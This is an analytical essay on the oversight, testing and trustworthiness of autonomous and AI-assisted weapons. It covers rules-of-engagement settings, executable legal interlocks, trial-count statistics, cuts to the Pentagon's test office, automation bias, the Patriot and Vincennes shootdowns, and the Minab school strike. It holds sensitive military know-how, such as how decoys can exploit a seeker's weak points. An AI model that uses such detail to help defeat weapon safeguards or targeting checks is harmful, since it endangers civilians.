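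Lost communications also remove a safeguard that commanders usually have. Cole and colleagues end their model targeting checklist with a duty to keep monitoring an attack that has passed every check, and to reassess it if circumstances change. A commander who can't see or reach her munition can't do this, so she needs a wider margin when she first approves the flight.

The handbook also lets a senior commander "retain" a rule, which leaves it dormant until that commander activates it. Activation by radio is fairly safe if the munition does nothing when no message arrives. But jamming could block a later message withdrawing the permission. The permission should therefore expire after a few minutes unless someone renews it.

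### Partners with different rules

Coalition forces can fight side by side under different rules. American forces under a multinational commander follow the multinational force's rules for the mission if the Secretary of Defense authorises it. When American forces stay under American command but work alongside allies, the partners should make reasonable efforts to agree on common rules. If they fail, the Americans use their own rules and inform the others before the operation. In either case, American forces keep their right of self-defence.

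A weapon that searches a wide area can cross from one set of rules into another. If an allied division controls the eastern third of the commander's rectangle, and the ally requires visual identification while the American rules accept a signal match, the munition could make an attack that the American rules permit but the ally forbids its own troops to make. The commander could exclude the eastern third, which would reduce her search area by 200 square kilometres. Alternatively, the ally could use a drone to confirm the radars in its sector before launch, so that the munition could still attack them.

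Cole and colleagues prefer that partners negotiate, and advise against applying the strictest rule held by any partner everywhere, although that would be easiest to program. They also recommend a table summarising each partner's rules, which would help the officer entering the settings.

Countries use the term "hostile intent" differently. Some treat it as a ground for self-defence, while others connect it with force used to accomplish the mission. If an allied computer labels a contact "hostile" and passes the contact to an American weapon, the label may be based on a test that the American rules don't use. The ally should also send the evidence and the rule behind the label.

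### A proposal to use control statuses

The American Mind essay proposes governing autonomous weapons through the weapons control statuses that commanders already use. The status available to a commander would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from civilians. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with large warships and little civilian traffic, an autonomous weapon might operate under "weapons free" or "weapons tight". In central Tehran it would operate under "weapons hold", and a human would authorise each engagement.

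Under the proposal, each decision would have a name and a person responsible for it, so investigators could ask after a mistake who had set the weapon to "free". Its answer to the objection that commanders can't be trusted with this choice is that they already make it for weapons with human crews.

That reply doesn't address a more serious objection, which is that trusting a commander to set a status doesn't establish that the weapon can apply it. A status works for a human crew because the crew supplies the judgement that the order leaves out, such as recognising an airliner or a ship in distress. An autonomous weapon has only what engineers and planners put into it, and for the radar-hunting munition, the free and tight statuses turned out to be equivalent.

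The environment may also be harder to classify than the two examples suggest. The Taiwan Strait is normally a busy shipping route, and traffic would be light only if merchant ships had left and stayed away. Control statuses could still be useful if doctrine stated exactly what each weapon does under free, tight and hold, and if no status allowed a weapon to operate outside its domain of use.

### A proposal to make the rules executable

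In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that the machine enforce the rules. An armed force would register each system and record the officer accountable for it. Planners would then write an ordinary operation order and pair its paragraphs with programmable clauses. Each clause would state a condition, a permitted or forbidden act, and any required notice. The approving officer would sign the plan cryptographically.

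Before the system acted, a component called a legal interlock would check the act against the clauses and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. For certain kinds of attack, several officers' interlocks would all have to allow the act. On a physical system, a chip would block any forbidden act. Without a radio link, the chip would apply the clauses loaded before launch, and the system's authority would lapse at the limits set in the plan.

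This could solve some of the brigade's problems. A record of versions would show whether the border distance came from the latest order. Two allies' systems could check an act against the same written restrictions. However, Blycha and colleagues' worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They are still running simulations to measure how much the system reduces harm.

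The main weakness is that the interlock can only check the data it receives. One of the decoy trucks beside the clinic would satisfy every clause on signal, position and time, so the interlock would allow the attack. Blycha and colleagues accept that the commander and the legal officer still have to judge who is a lawful target and how much harm is excessive.

Strict enforcement can also keep a mistake in force. They warn that "poor drafting can cause more harm than it prevents", and a munition out of contact would follow the last version of the rules it received. If a staff officer had signed a plan with the old five-kilometre border distance, the chip would enforce that distance. A commander who saw the signature and the interlock's approval might also check the plan less carefully than a handwritten order.

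The method is most promising for area, time and distance, because those conditions are easy to state and measure. For surrender and harm to civilians, a clause could block the launch until a named officer had recorded a judgement on each. The software could not check whether the judgements were right, but it could ensure that someone had made them before launch.

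## How much evidence can testing give a commander?

A munition can follow every setting that staff enter and still dive on a fishing boat if its seeker mistakes the boat's radar for the enemy's. Until the munition has a combat record, tests are the main way to learn how often this happens. The commander in the radar case did not run the tests and has, at best, a summary of them, from which she must infer what she can about her own rectangle tonight.

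### Four ways to check a weapon

Engineers and testers check a weapon in four ways, which overlap in practice.

| Check | Question | Example for the radar-hunting munition | What a commander learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did engineers build what the specification describes? | Does the search end at the time staff entered? | Whether the munition should keep to its settings |
| Validation | Does the weapon do the job its users need? | Does matching signals find the radars that threaten aircraft? | Whether it suits this kind of task |
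| Developmental testing | How does it perform under controlled conditions, and where does it fail? | Engineers fly the seeker past known transmitters at measured distances | Its technical limits |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary units use it successfully in realistic conditions? | A brigade launches it against a mock enemy who hides and jams | Roughly what to expect on a similar mission |

A weapon can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification calls for a seeker that recognises any radar transmitting for at least thirty seconds, and the software does this without error. If enemy crews have learned to transmit for ten seconds at a time, the weapon will still find almost nothing.

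Operational tests come closest to the commander's situation, but there are usually few of them, because each one uses a munition, a test range and a unit's time. Developmental tests can supply far more encounters, since an aircraft can carry the seeker past dozens of transmitters in one flight without launching anything. But they are less realistic, because engineers choose where the transmitters stand and often nobody is trying to fool the seeker.

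### What American testers must do

The Department of Defense requires all four checks for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how it buys them or whether its central test officials oversee the programme. Testers must try each weapon against adversaries who adapt, look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and repeatedly test the weapon's resistance to cyberattack.

For a weapon that uses AI, the tests have to show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If the requirements omit dummy radars with working transmitters, the seeker can pass without being tested against one. Testable requirements are harder to write for target recognition than for most other functions. "End the search by four o'clock" has an obvious pass mark, but "recognise the radar in realistic conditions" means little until someone lists the conditions.

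Retests after a software change must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The chief weapons tester sets standards for the data that programmes collect from weapons in the field. Collecting this data is difficult when a munition destroys itself. If it has no radio link, any recording of what its seeker detected is probably lost in the explosion, and investigators must examine the crater instead.

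### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers expose the munition to a number of harmless transmitters, *n*, and it correctly ignores them all. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below *p* need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

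| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing that a munition's error rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. If the munition makes one error during testing, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the claim that its error rate is below 1 per cent.

Statisticians call this confidence, in a different sense from the commander's. They mean that a munition with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would get through 299 trials without error at most 5 times in 100. But a munition with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of doing so. Testers who reject every weapon that makes an error will therefore reject many that are good enough. To avoid this, they need to plan for more trials and allow a few errors.

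The number of trials changes what the commander can conclude from a test report. In the earlier examples, the seeker wrongly matched 1 in 100 other transmitters. If that figure comes from a single error in 100 encounters, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7 per cent. At that higher rate, the expected number of wrong matches along the coast with one enemy radar and forty ships' radars would be 1.9 instead of 0.4, and only about a third of the matches would be right.

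The officer who wanted to send his munition over a port had seen forty successful flights over desert. If he counts them as forty trials without failure, he can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails on fewer than about 7 flights in 100.

The calculation works only if the trials are something like a random sample of what the munition will meet on the mission. Flying the seeker past the same fishing boat 299 times would show little about how it handles other vessels. Suppose the munition passes 299 varied trials, but a tenth of the transmitters in the commander's area are of an untested type, and the seeker gets those wrong 20 per cent of the time. Its overall error rate could then be as high as 2.9 per cent, almost three times the limit the tests appeared to establish.

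### Why the same score means different things in different places

The seeker's matches were less trustworthy along the crowded coast, and the same effect can be much stronger where targets are even rarer. A hypothetical classifier, a program that sorts objects into hostile and harmless, detects 95 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows its results for 1,000 objects.

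| Share of objects that are hostile | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| One in fifty | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| One in five hundred | 2 | 20 | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but when hostile objects are rare, the wrong alerts catch up with the right ones.

A single accuracy figure can hide how often alerts are wrong. The classifier sorts 96.5 per cent of objects correctly when half are hostile, and about 98 per cent when one in fifty is, even though half its alerts are wrong in the second case. A program that never flagged anything would also score 98 per cent in that case. The commander therefore needs the detection rate and the false-alert rate separately, along with her own staff's estimate of what is in the area.

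If one object in fifty is hostile, engineers would have to cut the false-alert rate from 2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent for 98 per cent of alerts to be right. They would then need about 7,500 trials without error to show that they had succeeded. It may be easier to keep the weapon out of places where targets are rare, or to have a person check each alert.

### When the battlefield differs from the test range

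A weapon's error rates in an operation can differ from those in testing, even when the commander has a good test record and a good estimate of what is in her area. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, collects 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems from hundreds of documents, for commanders to use as a checklist before an operation. One group concerns whether the tests represented the depth, breadth and complexity of the intended environment as far as practicable. Another concerns whether the mission's length and area invalidate the earlier risk assessment.

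The simplest reason for a change is that conditions shift after the test, which can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a fishing fleet buys new radars or the enemy updates its radar software, and the seeker then receives signals unlike those in its library.

An enemy can cause more errors than chance would because he can look for the weapon's weak point and use it repeatedly. Suppose one kind of signal in a thousand fools the seeker. In 299 trials with randomly chosen signals, testers have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding it. An enemy who finds it can put it on every decoy he owns, and the error rate in combat may then be close to 100 per cent. Testers can reduce this danger by paying a team of specialists to attack the weapon, but they can't know whether the enemy's specialists are better.

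Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, raise a similar problem for weapons that recognise people. Potential targets may change their appearance and behaviour, using disguise, camouflage or decoys. Testers also can't check how the system handles finer differences if the dataset is too coarse, and more detailed data take more time and money to produce.

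Jamming can hide a real radar, shift the munition's estimate of its own position and cut off the operator who was meant to catch mistakes, all at the same time. Testers who examined each effect separately may not know what happens when they occur together. Conn and colleagues point out that an error in one component can cause errors in others, and that the links between components can make the original cause hard to trace.

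Weapons can also interfere with one another in ways that solo tests would not reveal. Suppose four munitions, each perfect in solo tests, arrive together over four enemy radars, and each picks a radar at random. On average they will destroy only 2.7 of the four, because some will dive on the same radar.

### What published results show

Little data has been published on how well military systems recognise targets, and what exists usually lacks the details a commander would need. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for detecting missiles in sensor data. Its developers had trained it on views of a single missile from an oblique angle. When they gave it data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence score was about 90 per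 cent.

Maven, American software that finds objects in military imagery, also became less accurate when conditions changed. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and that Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in snow.

These results support the argument that performance can collapse outside familiar conditions, but they are poor evidence about any current weapon. Both systems advised analysts rather than launching attacks, and the technology has advanced since. Neither public account included the number of trials or a false-alert rate, so a commander couldn't use the results to calculate how many alerts would be correct.

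Armed forces have reasons to keep better figures secret, because an enemy who knew that a seeker failed in snow, or which signals were in its library, would know how to defeat it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI, acknowledges that many details of such systems may be classified and that outside discussion depends partly on educated guesswork.

Commanders may learn little about reliability from what suppliers do publish. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine, claims to have collected ten billion images, including two billion from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues note that its system's overall reliability remains unclear. A large collection of images may help train a program, but its size doesn't show how often the program names the wrong person.

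### The case for fielding a weapon sooner

Critics of long test campaigns reply that a military at war doesn't have time for 2,995 trials. While testers work, aircrews may be flying against the radars that the munition was built to destroy. The people and older weapons that it would replace also make mistakes (in the Maven figures, soldiers misidentified tanks about one time in six), and often nobody has measured their error rates to the same standard.

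This is a good reason to compare weapons with the real alternatives. Suppose records show that aircrews attack the wrong transmitter 5 times in 100. Testers then need only 59 error-free trials to show that the munition does better, far fewer than they would need to prove an error rate below 0.1 per cent. One of the questions that Stumborg and colleagues collected is whether autonomy brings a military advantage, including less harm to bystanders, that justifies any added risk.

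But the comparison shows very little if the aircrews' record comes from a crowded coast and the munition's from an empty desert. The number of attacks also matters, as well as the error rate. A cheap munition with an error rate of 2 per cent that a brigade uses 500 times will make about 10 wrong attacks, while aircrews with an error rate of 5 per cent who attack 100 times will make about 5.

Urgency may also justify accepting weaker evidence, but it does not make that evidence stronger. A ship's captain facing a new missile can reasonably switch on a gun that has passed only 59 trials, because she would probably lose the ship without it. She still has evidence only that the gun's error rate is below 5 per cent. For less desperate cases, the British rule that confidence should match reliance suggests fielding the weapon early but relying on it only a little at first.

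### Learning from use

Staged fielding puts that compromise into practice. A brigade might first use the munition over open desert, with an operator confirming every match before the munition attacks. The operator protects bystanders, and recording what the seeker would have attacked without her gives the brigade realistic trials. If the seeker encounters 299 harmless transmitters without wrongly matching any of them, the brigade could let the munition attack on its own over desert. The brigade would have to start again with an operator before using the munition over a port.

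The first stage still needs senior approval, because even a prototype in operational use counts as fielded. Staging works only if someone is willing to stop, and a unit that has built its plans around the munition may be reluctant to withdraw it after two wrong matches.

Simulation can supply trials much faster. A computer might run 100,000 encounters overnight, and if the weapon made no errors, testers could put its error rate below about 0.003 per cent, but only in the simulated world. If the programmers left out the way signals reflect off water, no number of runs would reveal the mistakes those reflections cause. Testers can check the simulation by comparing its predictions with the results of live flights. If it predicts 5 missed radars in 100 and the flights produce 12, the commander should not rely on its other predictions. Simulation can also help testers find the conditions in which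 the weapon seems weakest, so that they can use their few live flights to test it in those conditions.

Incident reports, such as those in the repository proposed in the Senate committee's draft bill, can reveal problems that both tests and simulations missed. To calculate a rate, analysts also need to know how often units used the weapon. Three wrong attacks in 60 flights would be alarming, while three in 6,000 might be better than expected from the tests. Incidents can also go unnoticed, especially when nobody sees what a munition hit.

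Good records help investigators find out why something went wrong. Stumborg and colleagues recommend logging a system's inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes. Conn and colleagues take aviation as their model, where crash investigators look for causes throughout an aircraft's life, from design to use. They propose that developers keep a database for each weapon that records every autonomous function, its known risks and what users need to learn about it. A commander could use this database to check whether an earlier incident was relevant to her mission.

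### What has happened to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the chief weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The armed services run most of the tests themselves. For weapons on its oversight list, the office gives a second opinion from people who don't depend on a programme's success.

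In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said redundant and non-essential work was affecting "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems".

According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, the Pentagon's testing-oversight office went from 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June, then back up to 45 by January 2026. Other accounts give different starting totals. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) put the workforce at 94 before the cut, and a critical letter published by Senator Warren's office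 (2026) gives 126 civilian posts.

The office's budget fell later than its staffing. According to the letter, the 2025 reorganisation cut the budget by almost 80 per cent, but no such cut appears in the office's main account for 2026. The figures below come from the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) and its successor, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from a draft spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

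| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 336.7 | Actual |
| 2025 | 348.7 | Actual |
| 2026 | 336.1 | Enacted |
| 2027 | 112.4 | Administration's request |
| 2027 | 127.4 | House subcommittee's draft, June 2026 |

Before the administration proposed this two-thirds cut for 2027, Congress had passed a law requiring the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to do its job.

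The Department of War asked for $3.8 billion for test and evaluation technology in 2027, up from about $305 million in 2025, while planning to reduce the office that judges whether the services use such tools well. The same request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly 500 times the amount for the test office, although almost all of the group's money depends on mandatory spending outside the ordinary annual budget.

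The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. These staff had seen colleagues lose their jobs and might be inclined to stress the damage, but the loss of posts and programmes is documented.

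Former officials disagreed about how much the cuts to the Defense Department's test office matter. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. Others said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

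The office may be especially likely to miss new autonomous weapons bought through the Pentagon's faster routes. One of these, the middle tier of acquisition, skips some of the usual steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The services still have to test an autonomous weapon on this route, but the office won't normally check whether their tests were realistic unless the weapon is on the list.

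Outsiders have also lost access to the testing office's findings. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August that the testing office had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Warren's office says that the annual reports had disappeared by 31 July, that all of them were unclassified, and that the law requires an unclassified version whenever the testing office gives Congress a restricted one. A commander may still be able to get classified results through official channels, but researchers and journalists are now less likely to spot a weak test before she relies on the weapon.

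## Do commanders trust these weapons as much as the evidence warrants?

Good test results help a commander only if her trust in the weapon roughly matches what they support. Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the weapon's actual reliability. In the invented figures used earlier, about 99 in 100 of the radar-hunting munition's matches are correct in the commander's rectangle, and about 70 in 100 are correct along the crowded coast. If she is 85 per cent sure of a match in both places, her confidence is about right on average, but too low in the rectangle and too high on the coast.

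It's hard to measure whether one commander's confidence in a weapon matches its reliability. That requires comparing many predictions with outcomes, but a brigade commander may launch a dozen munitions in a war and never learn what half of them hit. The evidence therefore comes from experiments on how people use machine advice and from inquiries into accidents.

Researchers distinguish automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternatives. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). For example, an operator who approves an attack on a decoy because the screen labels it a radar may be showing automation bias. Algorithm aversion can lead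 a captain to ignore a correct missile warning because she distrusts computers. The same person can make both errors, and correcting one does not necessarily correct the other.

### The West Point experiment

The most direct recent evidence is a survey of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Samotin works at West Point. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that used the same task.

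Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the hardest rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing, and the advice could be right or wrong. These options made eight experimental conditions, and a ninth had no advice. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

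| Measure | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The estimates in the fourth row are higher because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong. They also adjust for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and beliefs about AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the others. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the others did.

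The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. They describe the count as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so the cadets should have received advice in about 519 easier rounds. The table counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as rejecting correct advice, and the 44 per cent figure would be a poor measure of aversion.

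### Were the cadets well calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues also describe the cadets as better calibrated, because they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent). In the comparison group, the description made almost no difference. The ratio is safer to rely on than the percentages, because the summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups.

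The cadets were sensible to consider testing, but the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets trusted an adviser more when it was described as reliable, and the experiment couldn't show whether they would also trust it more if it actually were. A commander who relies on a munition's test certificate takes a similar risk if her mission differs from the tests.

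It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it, disagreeing on balance that AI is more accurate than humans, while the comparison group agreed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but accept that they can't prove it. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for group. The comparison group's practice score was also only 52 per cent, when guessing would give about 50, so its members had less reason to stick to their first answers. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but may not have accounted for how hard people tried.

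The two surveys took place three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. The comparison group was also mostly from outside the United States. The task could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. These errors may be the more dangerous kind for an autonomous weapon. For example, the commander's staff might not look for trucks beside a clinic because nothing in the munition's data suggests a problem.

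### What earlier experiments found

Older experiments measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to report. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students without an aid.

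A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A long run of good results, like the forty successful flights the officer saw over the desert, gives commanders a reason to trust a weapon but also makes them less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

The original analysis of the 2022 survey found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than those with a lot. Those with the least knowledge were slightly inclined to distrust AI. A short briefing on AI could therefore make some officers more confident without improving their judgement.

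None of these experiments tested serving commanders with real weapons. Kahn and colleagues call theirs the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were students looking at pictures. The decisions also differed, because a cadet accepts or rejects advice about one aircraft, while the commander in the radar case decides whether to launch a munition that will choose its target later. How well people make that launch decision is still largely unknown.

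### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Accidents show what happens with real weapons, but not how often crews make the right decision. The Patriot air-defence system's software tracks and classifies approaching objects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry's summary, published in 2004, the software used very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

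The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment sent an electronic request for the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, but no reply came, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The battery did not have the codes for a second, simpler identification mode. Some of its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had incomplete information about the surrounding airspace. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

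The board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew could have waited, and the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the original classification had been correct, the crew might have been killed while they waited.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the unit had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre adds that the crew believed a ballistic missile was approaching and brought their launchers from standby to ready. The system was in an automatic firing mode, so it launched without a separate order. If that account is right, the crew misidentified the jet and also did not understand that readying the launchers would cause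 the system to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in a 2005 review of Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about four false alarms. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong, because real missiles were so rare.

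The crew that shot down the Tornado had little with which to check the software and did what they had been trained to do, so it is hard to call the shootdown a case of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues place the fault with the organisation, rather than in one operator's psychology, when its procedures teach people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system more than its tests could justify in such crowded skies.

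The Defense Science Board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also called for better electronic identification and better sharing of information between air-defence units. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the response to the shootdowns, argued in 2017 that the Army had still not done enough to improve crew training.

### Vincennes, where people misread good data

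Fifteen years before the Patriot accidents, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake. Their ship, equipped with the Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry attributed the mistaken reports largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

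The inquiry indicates that the Aegis crew had correct data about the airliner available, but some of them seem to have misread or misremembered it. The displays made these mistakes easier, because the large screens did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it from smaller displays and work out for themselves whether the number was rising. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry supports a narrower claim, because crew members who never took in the correct data can't have rejected it.

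A general order to trust machines more would have helped the Vincennes crew, who relied too little on their system's data, but made things worse for the Patriot crew, who relied too much on theirs. An order to trust machines less would have had the opposite effect.

### A mistaken order without AI

A commander can also be badly wrong without any machine advice. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), the former leader of a US Army Ranger platoon describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. He was twenty hours into it when radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

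Ramos had three sources that agreed, but they may not have been independent, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see movement as hostile. If each source had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong once in 1,000 times. If one mistaken belief affected all three, they could all be wrong nearly once in ten times.

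Ramos concludes that AI should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but never make them. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped him, but that computers can't judge intent or context as a soldier can. His experience supports the point about software better than the point about judgement, because his own judgement failed and we don't know what a machine would have done in his place. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as the open ocean and structured airspace. But both Patriot shootdowns and the loss of Flight 655 involved aircraft, so an uncluttered background does not guarantee correct identification.

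### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, according to an Associated Press investigation described in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

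The US military used the Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI to the forces. The system now combines data from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, it identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

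Recommending a target is different from selecting and attacking one autonomously. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The UN mission found that cruise missiles hit the school, and the published accounts don't suggest that the missiles selected it autonomously. Minab therefore provides evidence about how people use machine recommendations, but little evidence about the reliability of autonomous weapons.

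No published official investigation has established what part AI played in the strike. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had any role, citing its investigation. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

Leaks and anonymous sources give more detail, but only the full findings could confirm it. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier,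 but others missed the analyst's note, and intelligence systems were not connected.

Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by EconoTimes, said military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Maven then included it among its recommended targets, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike.

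These accounts are compatible. If a database is wrong, software can pass on the error efficiently, and a person who checks the recommendation against the same database will find no discrepancy. That would be automation bias if staff ignored good reasons to doubt the recommendation. If nobody gave them the analyst's note, the main failure came earlier. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* adds that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

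Supporters of AI-assisted targeting hope it will reduce such mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Newer software might reduce it, but commanders shouldn't assume that it will.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Armed forces can try to bring commanders' trust in line with the evidence through training, exercises, better displays and more time. Each has some experimental support, mostly from civilian tasks.

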